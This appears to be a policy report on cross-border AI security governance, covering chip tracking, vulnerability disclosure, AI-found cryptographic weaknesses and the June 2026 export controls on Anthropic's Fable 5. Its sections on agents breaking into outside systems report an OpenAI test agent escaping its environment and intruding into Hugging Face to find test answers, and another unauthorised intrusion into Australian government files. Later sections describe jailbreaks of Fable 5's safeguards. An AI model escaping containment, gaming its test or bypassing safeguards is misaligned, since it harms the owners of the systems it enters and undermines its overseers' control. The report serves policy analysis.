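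By November the Senate had put the act into its version of the annual defence bill, though the administration had not endorsed it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). In early December the last congressional leader whose consent it needed agreed to keep it in the final bill. The text would have the Commerce Department require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Both chambers still have to pass the bill and the president has to sign it, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

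Nvidia has already decided to require "neoclouds" outside the US, companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software can track where processors are, for US government audits. Nvidia and other companies had previously argued through an industry group that tracking was untested and perhaps infeasible, and when Nvidia presented fleet-monitoring software in December 2025, it described the software as optional.

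Software that reports a chip's location is compatible with what Nvidia told China, because the customer knows about the software and it does not stop the chip, though it will not reassure everyone. An organisation that uses a service run from California loses little from location checks because it already accepts that the US government can stop the service, but a country that bought its own chips to avoid that dependence has much more to lose.

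Congress could reduce that drawback by prohibiting remote shut-off in the same law that requires the checks. It could also limit location reports to the chip's country, since US officials don't need to know the building to detect smuggling. Owners might worry less about inventory monitoring than tracking, particularly for disconnected machines, if they could report serial numbers and admit an occasional inspector. But inventory monitoring would be easier to cheat, because a dishonest owner could keep reporting chips it had already sold.

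## Reporting vulnerabilities and security incidents to other countries

Guarding weights and tracking chips protects the technology, but a model that is good at hacking can affect people who have never bought it. It may find a flaw in software that hospitals use on every continent, or break into a foreign computer during a test in California. Anyone who learns of such a flaw has a duty to tell the people who can fix it before attackers find it, and a developer whose model has harmed someone has a duty to tell the victim. Software makers and governments have decades of experience reporting flaws, but very little reporting what an AI model has done by itself.

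### How a flaw gets reported and fixed

The standard method is coordinated disclosure. Whoever finds a vulnerability privately tells the company or volunteers who maintain the software, and both sides keep quiet until users can protect themselves. American, British, Dutch and Japanese cybersecurity bodies describe good practice in a joint guide, CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026).

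Suppose a Dutch hospital's security team uses an American model to search for vulnerabilities in the hospital's patient-record software. A US company makes the software, and hospitals in 30 countries use it.

1. Find: the model reports that a stranger could read patients' files without logging in.
2. Confirm: the team checks that the flaw is real, because AI tools also raise false alarms. It should do no more than it needs to prove the point, and should not copy or change anyone's data.
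3. Tell the maintainer: the team writes to the address the company publishes for such reports. The guide suggests that the company reply within two or three business days. A national body such as CISA can act as go-between.
4. Patch: the company writes a fix, looks for similar flaws elsewhere in its code, and lets the team check the result.
5. Publish: the company releases the fix with a public notice and an entry in CVE, the standard catalogue of known flaws. If it fixed the flaw without mentioning it, far fewer hospitals would install the new version.

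If a company never answers, CISA may publish the flaw as early as 45 days after first trying to contact the company, even if no fix exists, according to CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program*.

The joint guide warns that keeping a flaw secret for longer does not necessarily reduce risk, because attackers may find it independently. If they have a 1% chance of finding it each day, the chance that they have found it is about 13% after two weeks and about 60% after 90 days. AI models that are good at hacking raise the daily chance, which makes any delay riskier. The guide adds that information about a flaw is more likely to leak when many people know it.

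A government that asks to be told of a flaw first becomes one more party holding the secret. This can help, since the government knows better than a software company which industries hostile hackers are targeting. But the government can also slow the process or use it for its own purposes. An intelligence agency may prefer to keep the flaw secret from the software's maintainer and use it for spying. Later, the government may ask the company to delay publication until its own agencies have installed the fix, which leaves foreign users, such as a Dutch hospital, exposed in the meantime.

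The United States uses the Vulnerability Equities Process to decide whether to disclose a flaw or keep it secret. CISA says that flaws outsiders report through its disclosure programme are exempt from this process. A foreign finder can therefore ask CISA for help without other agencies voting on whether to tell the software's maker. The joint guide also says that companies should accept reports regardless of the finder's nationality, although sanctions may rule out some people. The position of foreigners is much clearer in this reporting system than in the rules on who may use the models.

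### Gold Eagle, the US clearinghouse

The administration launched the Gold Eagle clearinghouse on 14 July 2026, under Executive Order 14409, to handle the large number of vulnerabilities that AI now finds. The Treasury houses it, with support from the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and CISA, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* notes that the order also required the Treasury to consult the national cyber director and the NSA on setting it up.

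Reports arrive through VINCE, an online platform that CISA sponsors and Carnegie Mellon University hosts. Software helps remove duplicates and false alarms, and engineers from industry and government decide which flaws to fix first. Officials told reporters that the programme would also use closed models, including Anthropic's Mythos, to look for flaws, according to CyberScoop's *White House details 'Gold Eagle' clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*. The programme is also meant to coordinate searches so that ten companies do not all scan the same software while other software goes unchecked.

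Participation in Gold Eagle is voluntary, and its launch announcement mentions no foreign government or agency. The White House (2026) names US departments, American infrastructure companies and open-source software partners, and promises warnings to defenders "across the Federal government and the private sector". Foreigners can still submit reports through VINCE, which accepts them from anyone, even anonymously. They also benefit when Gold Eagle gets open-source software fixed.

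Gold Eagle could tell American power companies how to protect themselves before a fix is ready, but it is unclear whether it will share these early warnings with allied agencies. The joint guide on disclosure came out the day after the launch, so the agencies already work together.

Experts doubt that Gold Eagle can handle the volume. Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security, told Cybersecurity Dive (*AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, 2026) that Gold Eagle would be valuable if it checked reports, merged duplicates and got fixes to everyone affected. But she said that CERT/CC, the Carnegie Mellon team that coordinates disclosure, has too few analysts for a programme of this size. Without more money, reports could wait for weeks or months. The security company Mandiant found in March that fixes already arrived an average of seven days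 after attackers had a working exploit.

Alex Stamos, security chief at the firm Corridor, sees no need for the programme because he thinks industry is doing the job well. The Linux Foundation's Akrites and the security firm Chainguard's Athena already coordinate fixes for open-source software, and some companies in Anthropic's and OpenAI's programmes for defenders take part in them, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The administration did not name the companies in Gold Eagle at its launch, though Anthropic has said it will join.

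Moussouris also warns that a central store of unpatched flaws is an attractive target. Some of those flaws are in software that foreign ministries and banks use, so a breach would endanger these institutions too, although they have no say in how the Treasury and its partners protect the store.

CISA's exemption from the Vulnerabilities Equities Process leaves another gap. The exemption covers flaws that outsiders report to CISA, but the executive order also directs the clearinghouse to find flaws itself. The exemption may not apply if an official finds a flaw with Mythos. The administration could settle this with a one-sentence public statement, which allies would have good reason to want.

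American companies hesitate to tell the government about an unrepaired flaw when they do not know what legal protection they will get, a former federal security chief said in GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring 'Machine Speed' to Cyber Defense*. The main protection comes from the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which shields companies from some lawsuits over what they share. The act expires on 11 December 2026, but the House has passed a defence bill that would extend it until 2035, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. At the launch, an official said that Gold Eagle would be "fundamentally challenged" without the law.

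Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required makers of connected products to report severe incidents and actively exploited flaws, according to TechInformed. They must send a first warning to a national response team and ENISA within 24 hours. An American company that sells software in Europe has to report such a flaw to European authorities regardless of what it tells Gold Eagle. Because the duty covers a flaw only once attackers are using it, governments collect fewer undisclosed flaws, but the warning comes late.

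### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

Coordinated disclosure works best when one maintainer can fix the problem in a few weeks. On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. No single company can fix these weaknesses, because everyone who uses the affected methods has to replace them, which takes years.

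| When | Who learned of it or spoke |
|---|---|
| "Recent months"; exact dates withheld | The companies find the weaknesses and promptly tell the US government |
| Before the public announcements | The NSA reportedly asks both companies to pause or restrict such research |
| 2 December | The NSA publicly urges a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers |
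| 3 December | The British government says it agrees with the US assessment |
| 5 December | The companies make their joint statement |

The companies consulted the US government closely on what to disclose and when. They did not name the affected algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact timeline. They said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the post-quantum standards published by NIST, the US standards institute.

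Britain provided the main confirmation from abroad. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's cybersecurity agency, the NCSC, said the discovery was new and valid, according to HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*. He too saw no immediate danger. The Record reported in December that the United States had briefed the agency. The prime minister's office called the threat to encryption significant but not immediate or widespread, according to CNA's *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat but risk not immediate*. It is unclear which other allies learned of the discovery before 2 December.

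There is a good case for this much secrecy. If the companies named an algorithm, other researchers with strong models would know where to look, and users could not replace it in time. Attackers can also record encrypted messages now and decrypt them once a method works, so publishing the details could expose years of old secrets. Telling a government first makes more sense here than for a flaw in hospital software.

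Deciding which government to tell, and which part of it, is harder. The NSA protects American communications but also breaks foreign ones, so a weakness in common cryptography is valuable to it. Accounts of its request to the companies differ. The New York Times reported that it asked them to suspend their cryptography research, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). HeadTopics reports that it asked them to confine the work to small teams that coordinate closely with the agency. A foreign ministry could see either request as sensible caution or as an attempt to keep the knowledge for American spies.

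The NSA has publicly urged people to abandon the affected methods, which it would be unlikely to do if it mainly wanted to exploit the weaknesses. The companies argue that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries, and they appear to be continuing their tests.

Foreign organisations still have to decide how fast to move, and they are getting conflicting signals. OpenAI and Anthropic, which know the details, plan to finish replacing their own cryptography in the first half of 2027, years earlier than they first intended. The NCSC told British organisations to keep to its existing timetable, which calls for the most urgent work to be done before 1 January 2031 and the rest by 2035. A bank in Lisbon cannot tell whether the companies are moving faster because they are rich, technically strong and attractive to spies, or because what they know worries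 them.

The same week, Anthropic openly published four papers, unrelated to the secret findings, on theoretical quantum attacks against two of the new post-quantum standards. Because these papers were public, outside cryptographers could check them. They concluded that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, far more than any realistic computer could perform, would not be nearly enough for the attack, according to ITPro's *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*. Outside cryptographers could not check the secret findings, and rumours spread that someone had broken RSA, one of the most widely used encryption methods. The Financial Times reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a common version.

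The US government could let cryptographers from several allied countries examine the findings under strict secrecy and publish a joint assessment of how urgent the replacement is. The assessment would reveal little to attackers, and the bank in Lisbon would no longer have to guess the urgency from the companies' own schedules.

### Agents that broke into outside systems

Someone who finds a flaw can take a few days to confirm it before reporting it, but a person whose files a model has just accessed needs to know immediately. In one of the two best-known cases of 2026, the affected company found the intrusion itself, and in the other, the public learned of the intrusion from a prime minister.

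An AI agent that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability first tried to leave its isolated environment on 9 July, according to BGR's *OpenAI Agent Launched An 'Unprecedented' Hack On Rival AI System*. On 11 July it got into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, looking for the answers to its test. The agent ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, told the FBI and announced it publicly the following week without knowing who was responsible. On 21 July OpenAI said its models were responsible.

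Accounts differ on when OpenAI noticed the incident. BGR reports that the company did not realise what had happened until after Hugging Face's announcement. According to The Media Line's *OpenAI Goes Rogue in 'Unprecedented' Attack, Hacks Startup During Testing*, OpenAI said its security team had also spotted the unusual behaviour during the incident. Both could be true if the team saw something odd but did not connect it to Hugging Face. Information Age's *OpenAI agent goes rogue in unprecedented hack* reports that Hugging Face had stopped the intrusion before the two companies spoke.

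Hugging Face reacted calmly and joined OpenAI's investigation and security researcher programme. According to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Admits Its AI Model Hacked Hugging Face During a Security Test*, its chief executive, Clem Delangue, called the intrusion "mind-blowing" and said Hugging Face had suspected a leading AI developer because the agent was so sophisticated. He also argued that no company could solve AI safety alone and in secret.

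For at least several days, Hugging Face was dealing with a skilled attacker it could not identify. A government in that position could react very differently, blaming a hostile state or concluding that the United States was spying on it. A prompt call from the developer is the easiest way to prevent such a mistake, because the developer has the records of what its model did.

Although American models had carried out the attack, safeguards on leading American models blocked Hugging Face from examining the logins the intruder had stolen, so the company analysed the attack with a freely available Chinese model. Developers could reduce this problem by giving victims immediate access to a version with fewer restrictions.

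The Australian case took much longer to become public. In late September, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed that an OpenAI model had gained unauthorised access to files on a government website, Business Standard reports. The intrusion happened in July, so at least seven weeks passed before the public heard. It is unclear when OpenAI or the Australian government discovered it, so the delay may have been due to slow detection, a private investigation or both. Albanese's announcement came in the same week as reports that Washington wanted American testers to see new models before British testers, and the timing made it awkward to argue that US testing alone was enough.

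Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, said the agent in the Hugging Face case had cheated on its assigned task rather than gone rogue (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*). That is a fair description, but the victim has to change passwords and check what the intruder read whether or not the agent was malicious.

Existing American channels do not fit these incidents well. Gold Eagle handles flaws, and companies should report active incidents through other channels, according to the law firm Wiley's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026). Those channels are mostly designed for victims to report unknown attackers. In these incidents, the developer knows or can find out who the attacker was, and the victim may be a foreign government. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, responded to the Hugging Face intrusion by calling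 for mandatory disclosure of security incidents and for international cooperation. President Trump has dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme", so a common reporting rule is unlikely to come from Washington soon.

### The European investigations

The European Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as December 2026, Bloomberg reported on 4 December. Both companies had disclosed that their agents got out of test environments and into other systems. By mid-October the Commission had asked both companies how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web.

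Some lawyers argue that the EU AI Act does not cover this kind of testing. The Act excludes research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market, which seems to describe an internal evaluation. But the exclusion does not extend to testing in real-world conditions. The companies can say that they never meant to test in the real world, to which the Commission can answer that an agent inside another company's live systems is in the real world, whatever its developer intended.

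The dates may also help the Commission. The US administration cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch on 8 July, the day before the agent first tried to leave its environment. If GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale in Europe, the exclusion for unreleased models would not clearly cover a test of it. OpenAI has a better argument that the exclusion covers the stronger model that took part, which was still unreleased.

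If the lawyers are right, the Act covers a model once customers can use it with its safeguards on, but not while the developer tests it with them off. That would be a strange result for a law about systemic risk. But if the Act does cover testing, companies may stop reporting incidents, since the Commission would be investigating them over incidents they had disclosed themselves. The Commission could reduce that risk by publicly treating fast, complete disclosure as a reason for a lower fine.

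### The accord with the White House

The US administration has chosen a voluntary agreement. CNA reports that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have signed an accord with the White House, and that members of the administration's AI task force met the companies' representatives on 3 December and set dates for carrying it out.

| Date | What the companies agreed to |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
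| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for controls that keep models from entering systems in unexpected ways |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

The controls address the right problem, since better containment would have prevented the Hugging Face intrusion. The deadlines are also soon enough that outsiders could notice a missed one. But each company hires its own auditor, and the published milestones do not require the company to share the findings with anyone abroad or to tell the victim when containment fails.

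The companies could add that duty without waiting for a treaty by promising to contact the owner of any system their models enter, and the owner's national response team, within 24 hours of finding out. They would report what the model read or changed, whether they still hold any of the data, and which flaws the owner needs to fix. Any that sell connected products in Europe already need staff who can meet a 24-hour deadline under the Cyber Resilience Act.

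## Cutting off foreign access: the June 2026 export controls

A government may decide not to wait for a developer to fix a reported vulnerability. In June 2026, Amazon told US officials that its researchers had got past the safeguards of Anthropic's newest public model. About a day later, the Commerce Department barred every foreign national from using that model and a closely related one. Nolan (2026), in *A warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic’s*, describes this as the first use of US export controls to halt a commercial AI model that the public was already using.

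### From release to return

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against hacking, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few partners in Project Glasswing. Fortune (2026) calls Fable 5 the first public version of a Mythos-class model.

The June controls named only Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Neither is the same as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to its first Glasswing partners in April. Some accounts confuse the models, including HSF Kramer's, which calls the April model Mythos 5.

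| Date | Step | Customers with Fable 5 | Customers with Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models | The public | A few Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | Commerce requires a licence for access by any foreign national | None | None |
| 26 June | Commerce exempts a list of organisations for Mythos 5 only | None | Listed US organisations |
| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls | None yet | Listed US organisations |
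| 1 July | Anthropic switches Fable 5 back on | The public | Listed US organisations, with others under discussion |

Before Fable 5's release, the US government, the UK AISI and several private organisations helped test its safeguards for thousands of hours in total, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the US government had also approved the release, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

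According to Anthropic's documentation, cited in CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), the UK AISI developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer tasks within days. Anthropic therefore already knew when Fable 5 went on sale that a skilled team could get past some of the model's safeguards.

Amazon's researchers then used a series of prompts to get Fable 5 to identify software flaws, and in one case to write code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. Nolan reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter with senior officials on 11 June. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power, so it had little obvious reason to damage the company. It is unclear whether Amazon ran the tests on its own initiative. One source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model.

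Accounts differ on what happened the next day. White House officials told Politico that they had spent hours asking Anthropic to work with them and used export controls as a last resort. David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. A source familiar with Anthropic told Fortune that the company got 90 minutes to pull the model and had heard nothing about a national security threat before then.

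Both sides may be partly right. Amodei knew about the complaint, since he had argued in several calls with officials that the bypass was narrow. The 90 minutes may have started only when the request became a formal demand.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Washington time on 12 June. It required a licence for any foreign national to access the two models "until further notice", and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). He cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get the models, but gave no specifics. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone that evening.

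Two weeks later Lutnick let a list of organisations and their foreign employees use Mythos 5, and let Anthropic's foreign employees work with it too. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he could change the list "at any time". The version with fewer safeguards came back first, but the government could vet a short list of organisations much more easily than the general public.

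### Why a bar on foreigners stopped everyone

An online service usually has a customer's email address, payment card and approximate location, but none of these reveals citizenship. Checking users' citizenship is even harder when the customer is a business. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) points out that foreign staff can reach a model indirectly, through a company's internal tools or through software agents that send requests automatically.

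Suppose a US insurer connects Fable 5 to its claims software through a single account. Four hundred employees, some of them on work visas, and a contractor in Manila use the software, and an agent sends requests overnight. Anthropic sees only requests from one American company. To comply with the order, Anthropic would need the insurer to check every employee and work out whose requests the agent was passing on.

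Switching the models off for everyone was the only quick way for Anthropic to be sure of obeying the order. It could have blocked foreign internet addresses that evening, but foreign nationals inside the United States would still have had access, and any mistake could have led to prosecution.

With more time, a developer could ask individuals for passports and make business customers certify who uses their accounts. This would be slow and expensive, and foreign users would have to hand identity documents to an American company.

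Anthropic's new privacy policy allows for better nationality checks, which could make the next suspension worse for foreigners. In June, American customers lost Fable 5 too, so they had the same reason as foreign customers to press for its return. If Anthropic can sort users by nationality, a future order could cut off only foreigners, who have much less influence in Washington.

### How one letter created a licence requirement

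Export controls usually start with a published rule. The Commerce Department lists a technology, and companies check the list before they sell. With an "is informed" letter, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) instead privately tells one company that it needs a licence for particular exports. The requirement applies immediately, without public notice or comment. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that BIS has used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

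Those letters mostly concerned particular buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026) calls the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented because it covered every foreign national in the world. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter:

- The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
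- An export regulation lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

The regulation is a poor basis for a worldwide ban. It could justify blocking a front company for Russian military intelligence, but it does not seem to justify blocking a hospital in Denmark.

The 2018 act is broader, but an export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before. On 18 June, four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether he had followed the act's requirements to consult other agencies and notify the public. Their letter, Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), contains twelve questions, including one about who decides whether access can resume.

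In July, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee that there had been no interagency review. According to S&P Global (2026), he said an "is informed" letter does not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review licence applications. That may be true of such letters in general, but it does not settle whether the 2018 act required more for an emerging technology.

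### Whether using a hosted model is an export

US law treats some transfers within the country as exports. If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States, the release counts as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. This is called a "deemed export", and the rule exists because people can take what they learn home with them. US permanent residents do not count as foreign persons.

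If a model's weights are controlled, letting an Indian engineer on a temporary visa open them in Anthropic's San Francisco office is probably a deemed export to India. It is much less clear that letting an Indian accountant in Ohio ask Fable 5 a question is also a deemed export, because the accountant receives only an answer and never sees the weights or source code.

In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) held that remote access to cloud software is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Mayer Brown notes that those opinions were still on the BIS website in June 2026. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that in 2016 BIS said potential access to a technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology.

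Congress also seems to have thought that BIS lacked this power. In January 2026 the House voted 369–22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote access to controlled items, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The bill was still before Congress at the end of July, Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) reports. Even if it passes, it may not cover most people who use a hosted model, because the Senate version applies only to rented computing infrastructure, according to IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*.

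Commerce could reply that access gives away some of the technology through distillation. The Harvard Law Review essay compares distillation to reconstructing source code from a finished program, which programmers can sometimes do with a lot of work. The deemed-export rule still leaves finished programs out, so it would be strange to treat distillation more strictly. However, Anthropic's complaints about large-scale distillation suggest that extracting a model's abilities is more practical than that comparison implies.

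The other reply is that the models' answers may themselves be technology, which the regulations define as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. Rozenshtein suggests that an answer explaining how to build a cyberattack tool could meet this definition, and a user who reads the answer has certainly received it. This is a better argument, but it would justify controlling only dangerous answers. Lutnick's letter controlled the models as a whole and did not identify any item that their answers would help someone build.

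Anthropic might also have invoked an exception for widely disseminated software, since millions of people could use Fable 5 for three days. But that defence is hard to reconcile with the argument that customers never receive the model. A company can make both arguments in court, though a judge may question whether access alone counts as dissemination.

The government's legal case is therefore strongest for weights and weakest for ordinary hosted use, which is what most foreign customers have. Commerce could give a future control a stronger legal basis by publishing it. Mayer Brown suggests a temporary category in the export rules, numbered 0Y521, with technical limits that apply to every developer. Foreign customers would then know before they buy which models could be restricted, although BIS would still have to show that remote use is an export. The January 2025 rule on weights was no substitute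 because it did not cover remote use.

### The Legion lawsuit

A court could have decided these questions. On 23 June Legion, a US legal software company whose developers include Canadians working from Canada, sued the government in federal court in Washington. Legion said that losing Fable 5 had caused "immediate, irreparable and existential" harm, according to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*. Its chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, worried that the government could impose the same controls on another AI company, such as OpenAI.

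Legion asked the court to cancel the order. It argued, among other things, that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the act and that the model's answers are informational materials, which another law protects from some trade restrictions.

The claim of existential harm is hard to accept in full. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, and Legion could still use the older models it had presumably relied on before. But a small company could fall behind if its competitors had a model as good as Fable 5, and losing a model that customers had used for a year would do far more harm.

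*Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026) reported on 7 July that Legion had dropped its claims after Commerce lifted the controls. Anthropic had negotiated instead of suing. Legion's case ended without a ruling on whether Commerce may stop foreigners from using a hosted model, so the government can claim that authority again.

### How dangerous the jailbreak was

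Almost everyone who has described the jailbreak in public has a stake in how serious it looks.

| Claim | Who made it | Their interest |
|---|---|---|
| The jailbreak made a cyber weapon usable | David Sacks | Defending the administration's decision |
| A group linked to China may already have used it | Unnamed sources, to Semafor | Unknown; they offered no public evidence |
| Weaker models could do the same | Anthropic | Getting its product back on sale |
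| The old and new safeguards are both extremely strong | CAISI, according to Anthropic | Anthropic chose what to report |
| The researchers got only ordinary defensive work | Katie Moussouris, a security expert | No stake in Anthropic that she mentions, but the company chose her and gave her the report |
| Fable 5 is not uniquely dangerous | More than 80 security executives and experts | Many use such models at work |

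Anthropic's claim is the easiest to check, at least in principle, because a tester can give other models the same code. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the flaws described in Amazon's report. It also says that at least eight models reproduced the one demonstration of an attack, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models. If that is right, an attacker who lost access to Fable 5 could have switched to a Chinese model that Commerce cannot control.

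But these tests show only what Amazon's researchers got from Fable 5, not the most an attacker could have got with the same technique, for example by using it on better-protected software. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos-class models. Few outsiders had read the report and could judge this claim.

Moussouris had read the report. In *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she wrote that the researchers had asked for the kind of help defenders need every day, and that Anthropic could not remove this ability without making the model worse at defence. She sits on a technical advisory committee of the Commerce Department, which issued the order, and previously helped negotiate exemptions for defenders from international controls on hacking tools. Her opinion deserves more weight than the open letter, whose other signatories, by her account, had not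 read the report.

Moussouris's warning was partly right, because the new classifier in Anthropic's fix also interrupts ordinary programming more often. After Fable 5 returned, she complained that "trigger-happy guardrails" were holding defenders back.

CAISI's position is the most puzzling. When asked whether BIS had done its own analysis before the order, Kessler pointed to CAISI as the part of the department that assesses models. But according to Anthropic, CAISI found even the original safeguards extraordinarily strong. CAISI may have changed its mind after more testing, or thought that even strong safeguards were not enough for this model. If CAISI published a short summary of its findings, outsiders could tell which explanation is right.

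The government had some reason to act quickly. On 12 June it had a report from a large and credible company, it suspected Chinese use, and, according to officials, the developer would not withdraw the model. Nobody could be certain that evening how far the technique went. A pause of a few days would have been defensible, but 18 days is much harder to justify because the government never published evidence against Anthropic's finding.

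The form of the order did not match the danger either, because on paper it left every American citizen, including criminals, free to use the jailbroken model. IAPP's *The Anthropic episode* argues that the bar on foreigners was probably a side effect of the only legal tool available at short notice, not an attempt to cut off Europe. That seems the most likely explanation. If it is right, the next urgent fear about a model may lead to another ban on foreigners, whether or not foreigners are the problem.

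Some critics suspect a political motive. Anthropic was already in court over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk, and the security experts noted in their letter that Commerce had left comparable OpenAI tools alone, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. Sacks denied any link to the Pentagon dispute, and an official told Axios that no other model on the market was as capable. The public evidence is not enough to establish the motive.

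### What Anthropic agreed to and what Commerce kept

Lutnick's letter of 30 June recorded three commitments by Anthropic, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026):

- to look for and deal with security risks proactively;
- to work with the government on protocols and standards for these models and future ones;
- to tell the government about malicious activity.

The detailed terms are not public. In its announcement, Anthropic promises to tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks, let them test the safeguards it builds in response, and show them its reports on attackers before publishing them. It also promises to set up teams to work on the government's security priorities and to help write a voluntary standard for the industry. These commitments are in addition to the early access and computing power it offered government testers.

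All of these commitments are to the US government. The published terms do not require Anthropic to warn foreign governments about a jailbreak or to give customers notice of a suspension. Foreign customers also have to accept that Anthropic may tell the US government about activity on their accounts that it considers malicious. This is reasonable when the customer is a criminal gang, but more sensitive when it is a foreign security agency whose legitimate testing looks like an attack.

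Commerce kept the power to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments. Lutnick did not define those circumstances, and Spencer Fane finds no promise of notice, a hearing or an appeal. Lutnick also wrote publicly that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*. "Approve" suggests that the model needed the government's permission, yet the executive order signed that same month disclaims any mandatory licensing of models.

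Other developers also have reason to pay attention, because Kessler told the House committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary process.

### A better-prepared suspension

A government may one day need to switch off a dangerous model within hours. CNAS recommends a standing process in which officials would reproduce a reported jailbreak, try variants of it and test it on other models. Their response could range from fixing the jailbreak, to limiting access to identity-verified users, to cutting off the public. Testing variants would also fill the main gap in Anthropic's evidence.

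| Part of the suspension | June 2026 | With preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A general risk of use by foreign military intelligence | A jailbreak that allows serious harm beyond what existing tools allow |
| Measure | A licence requirement for every foreign national | The mildest step that closes the gap |
| Notice | Reportedly 90 minutes | A day for the developer, with the evidence, unless attacks are under way |
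| Exemptions | None for two weeks | Vetted defenders from the start, hospitals through supervised accounts |
| Fallback | Older models, which customers had to switch to themselves | A substitute that customers have already tested |
| Review | "Until further notice" | After three days, then weekly |
| Return | No published terms | A test that both sides know from the start |

Changing the trigger would have made the biggest difference. If officials had needed to show that Fable 5 gave attackers something new, Anthropic's finding would probably have prevented a long suspension, provided CAISI could confirm it. Confirmation need not take weeks, since Anthropic had its first results on the day of the order. The jailbreak would stay usable during testing, which is a security risk. A government could allow a three-day emergency hold on weaker evidence and require the full test for anything longer.

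A narrower measure would also have helped a great deal. Fable 5 already passed blocked requests to Opus 4.8, so Anthropic could have sent all programming and security requests there for a few days and left Fable 5 available for translation, legal research and other work. Legion's developers would still have been unable to use Fable 5 to write software. An attacker might disguise a security request as something else, so this option suits a narrow jailbreak much better than a universal one. For a universal jailbreak that gives attackers a serious new ability, a full cut-off may be the narrowest measure that works. In that case it should cover everyone, including Americans.

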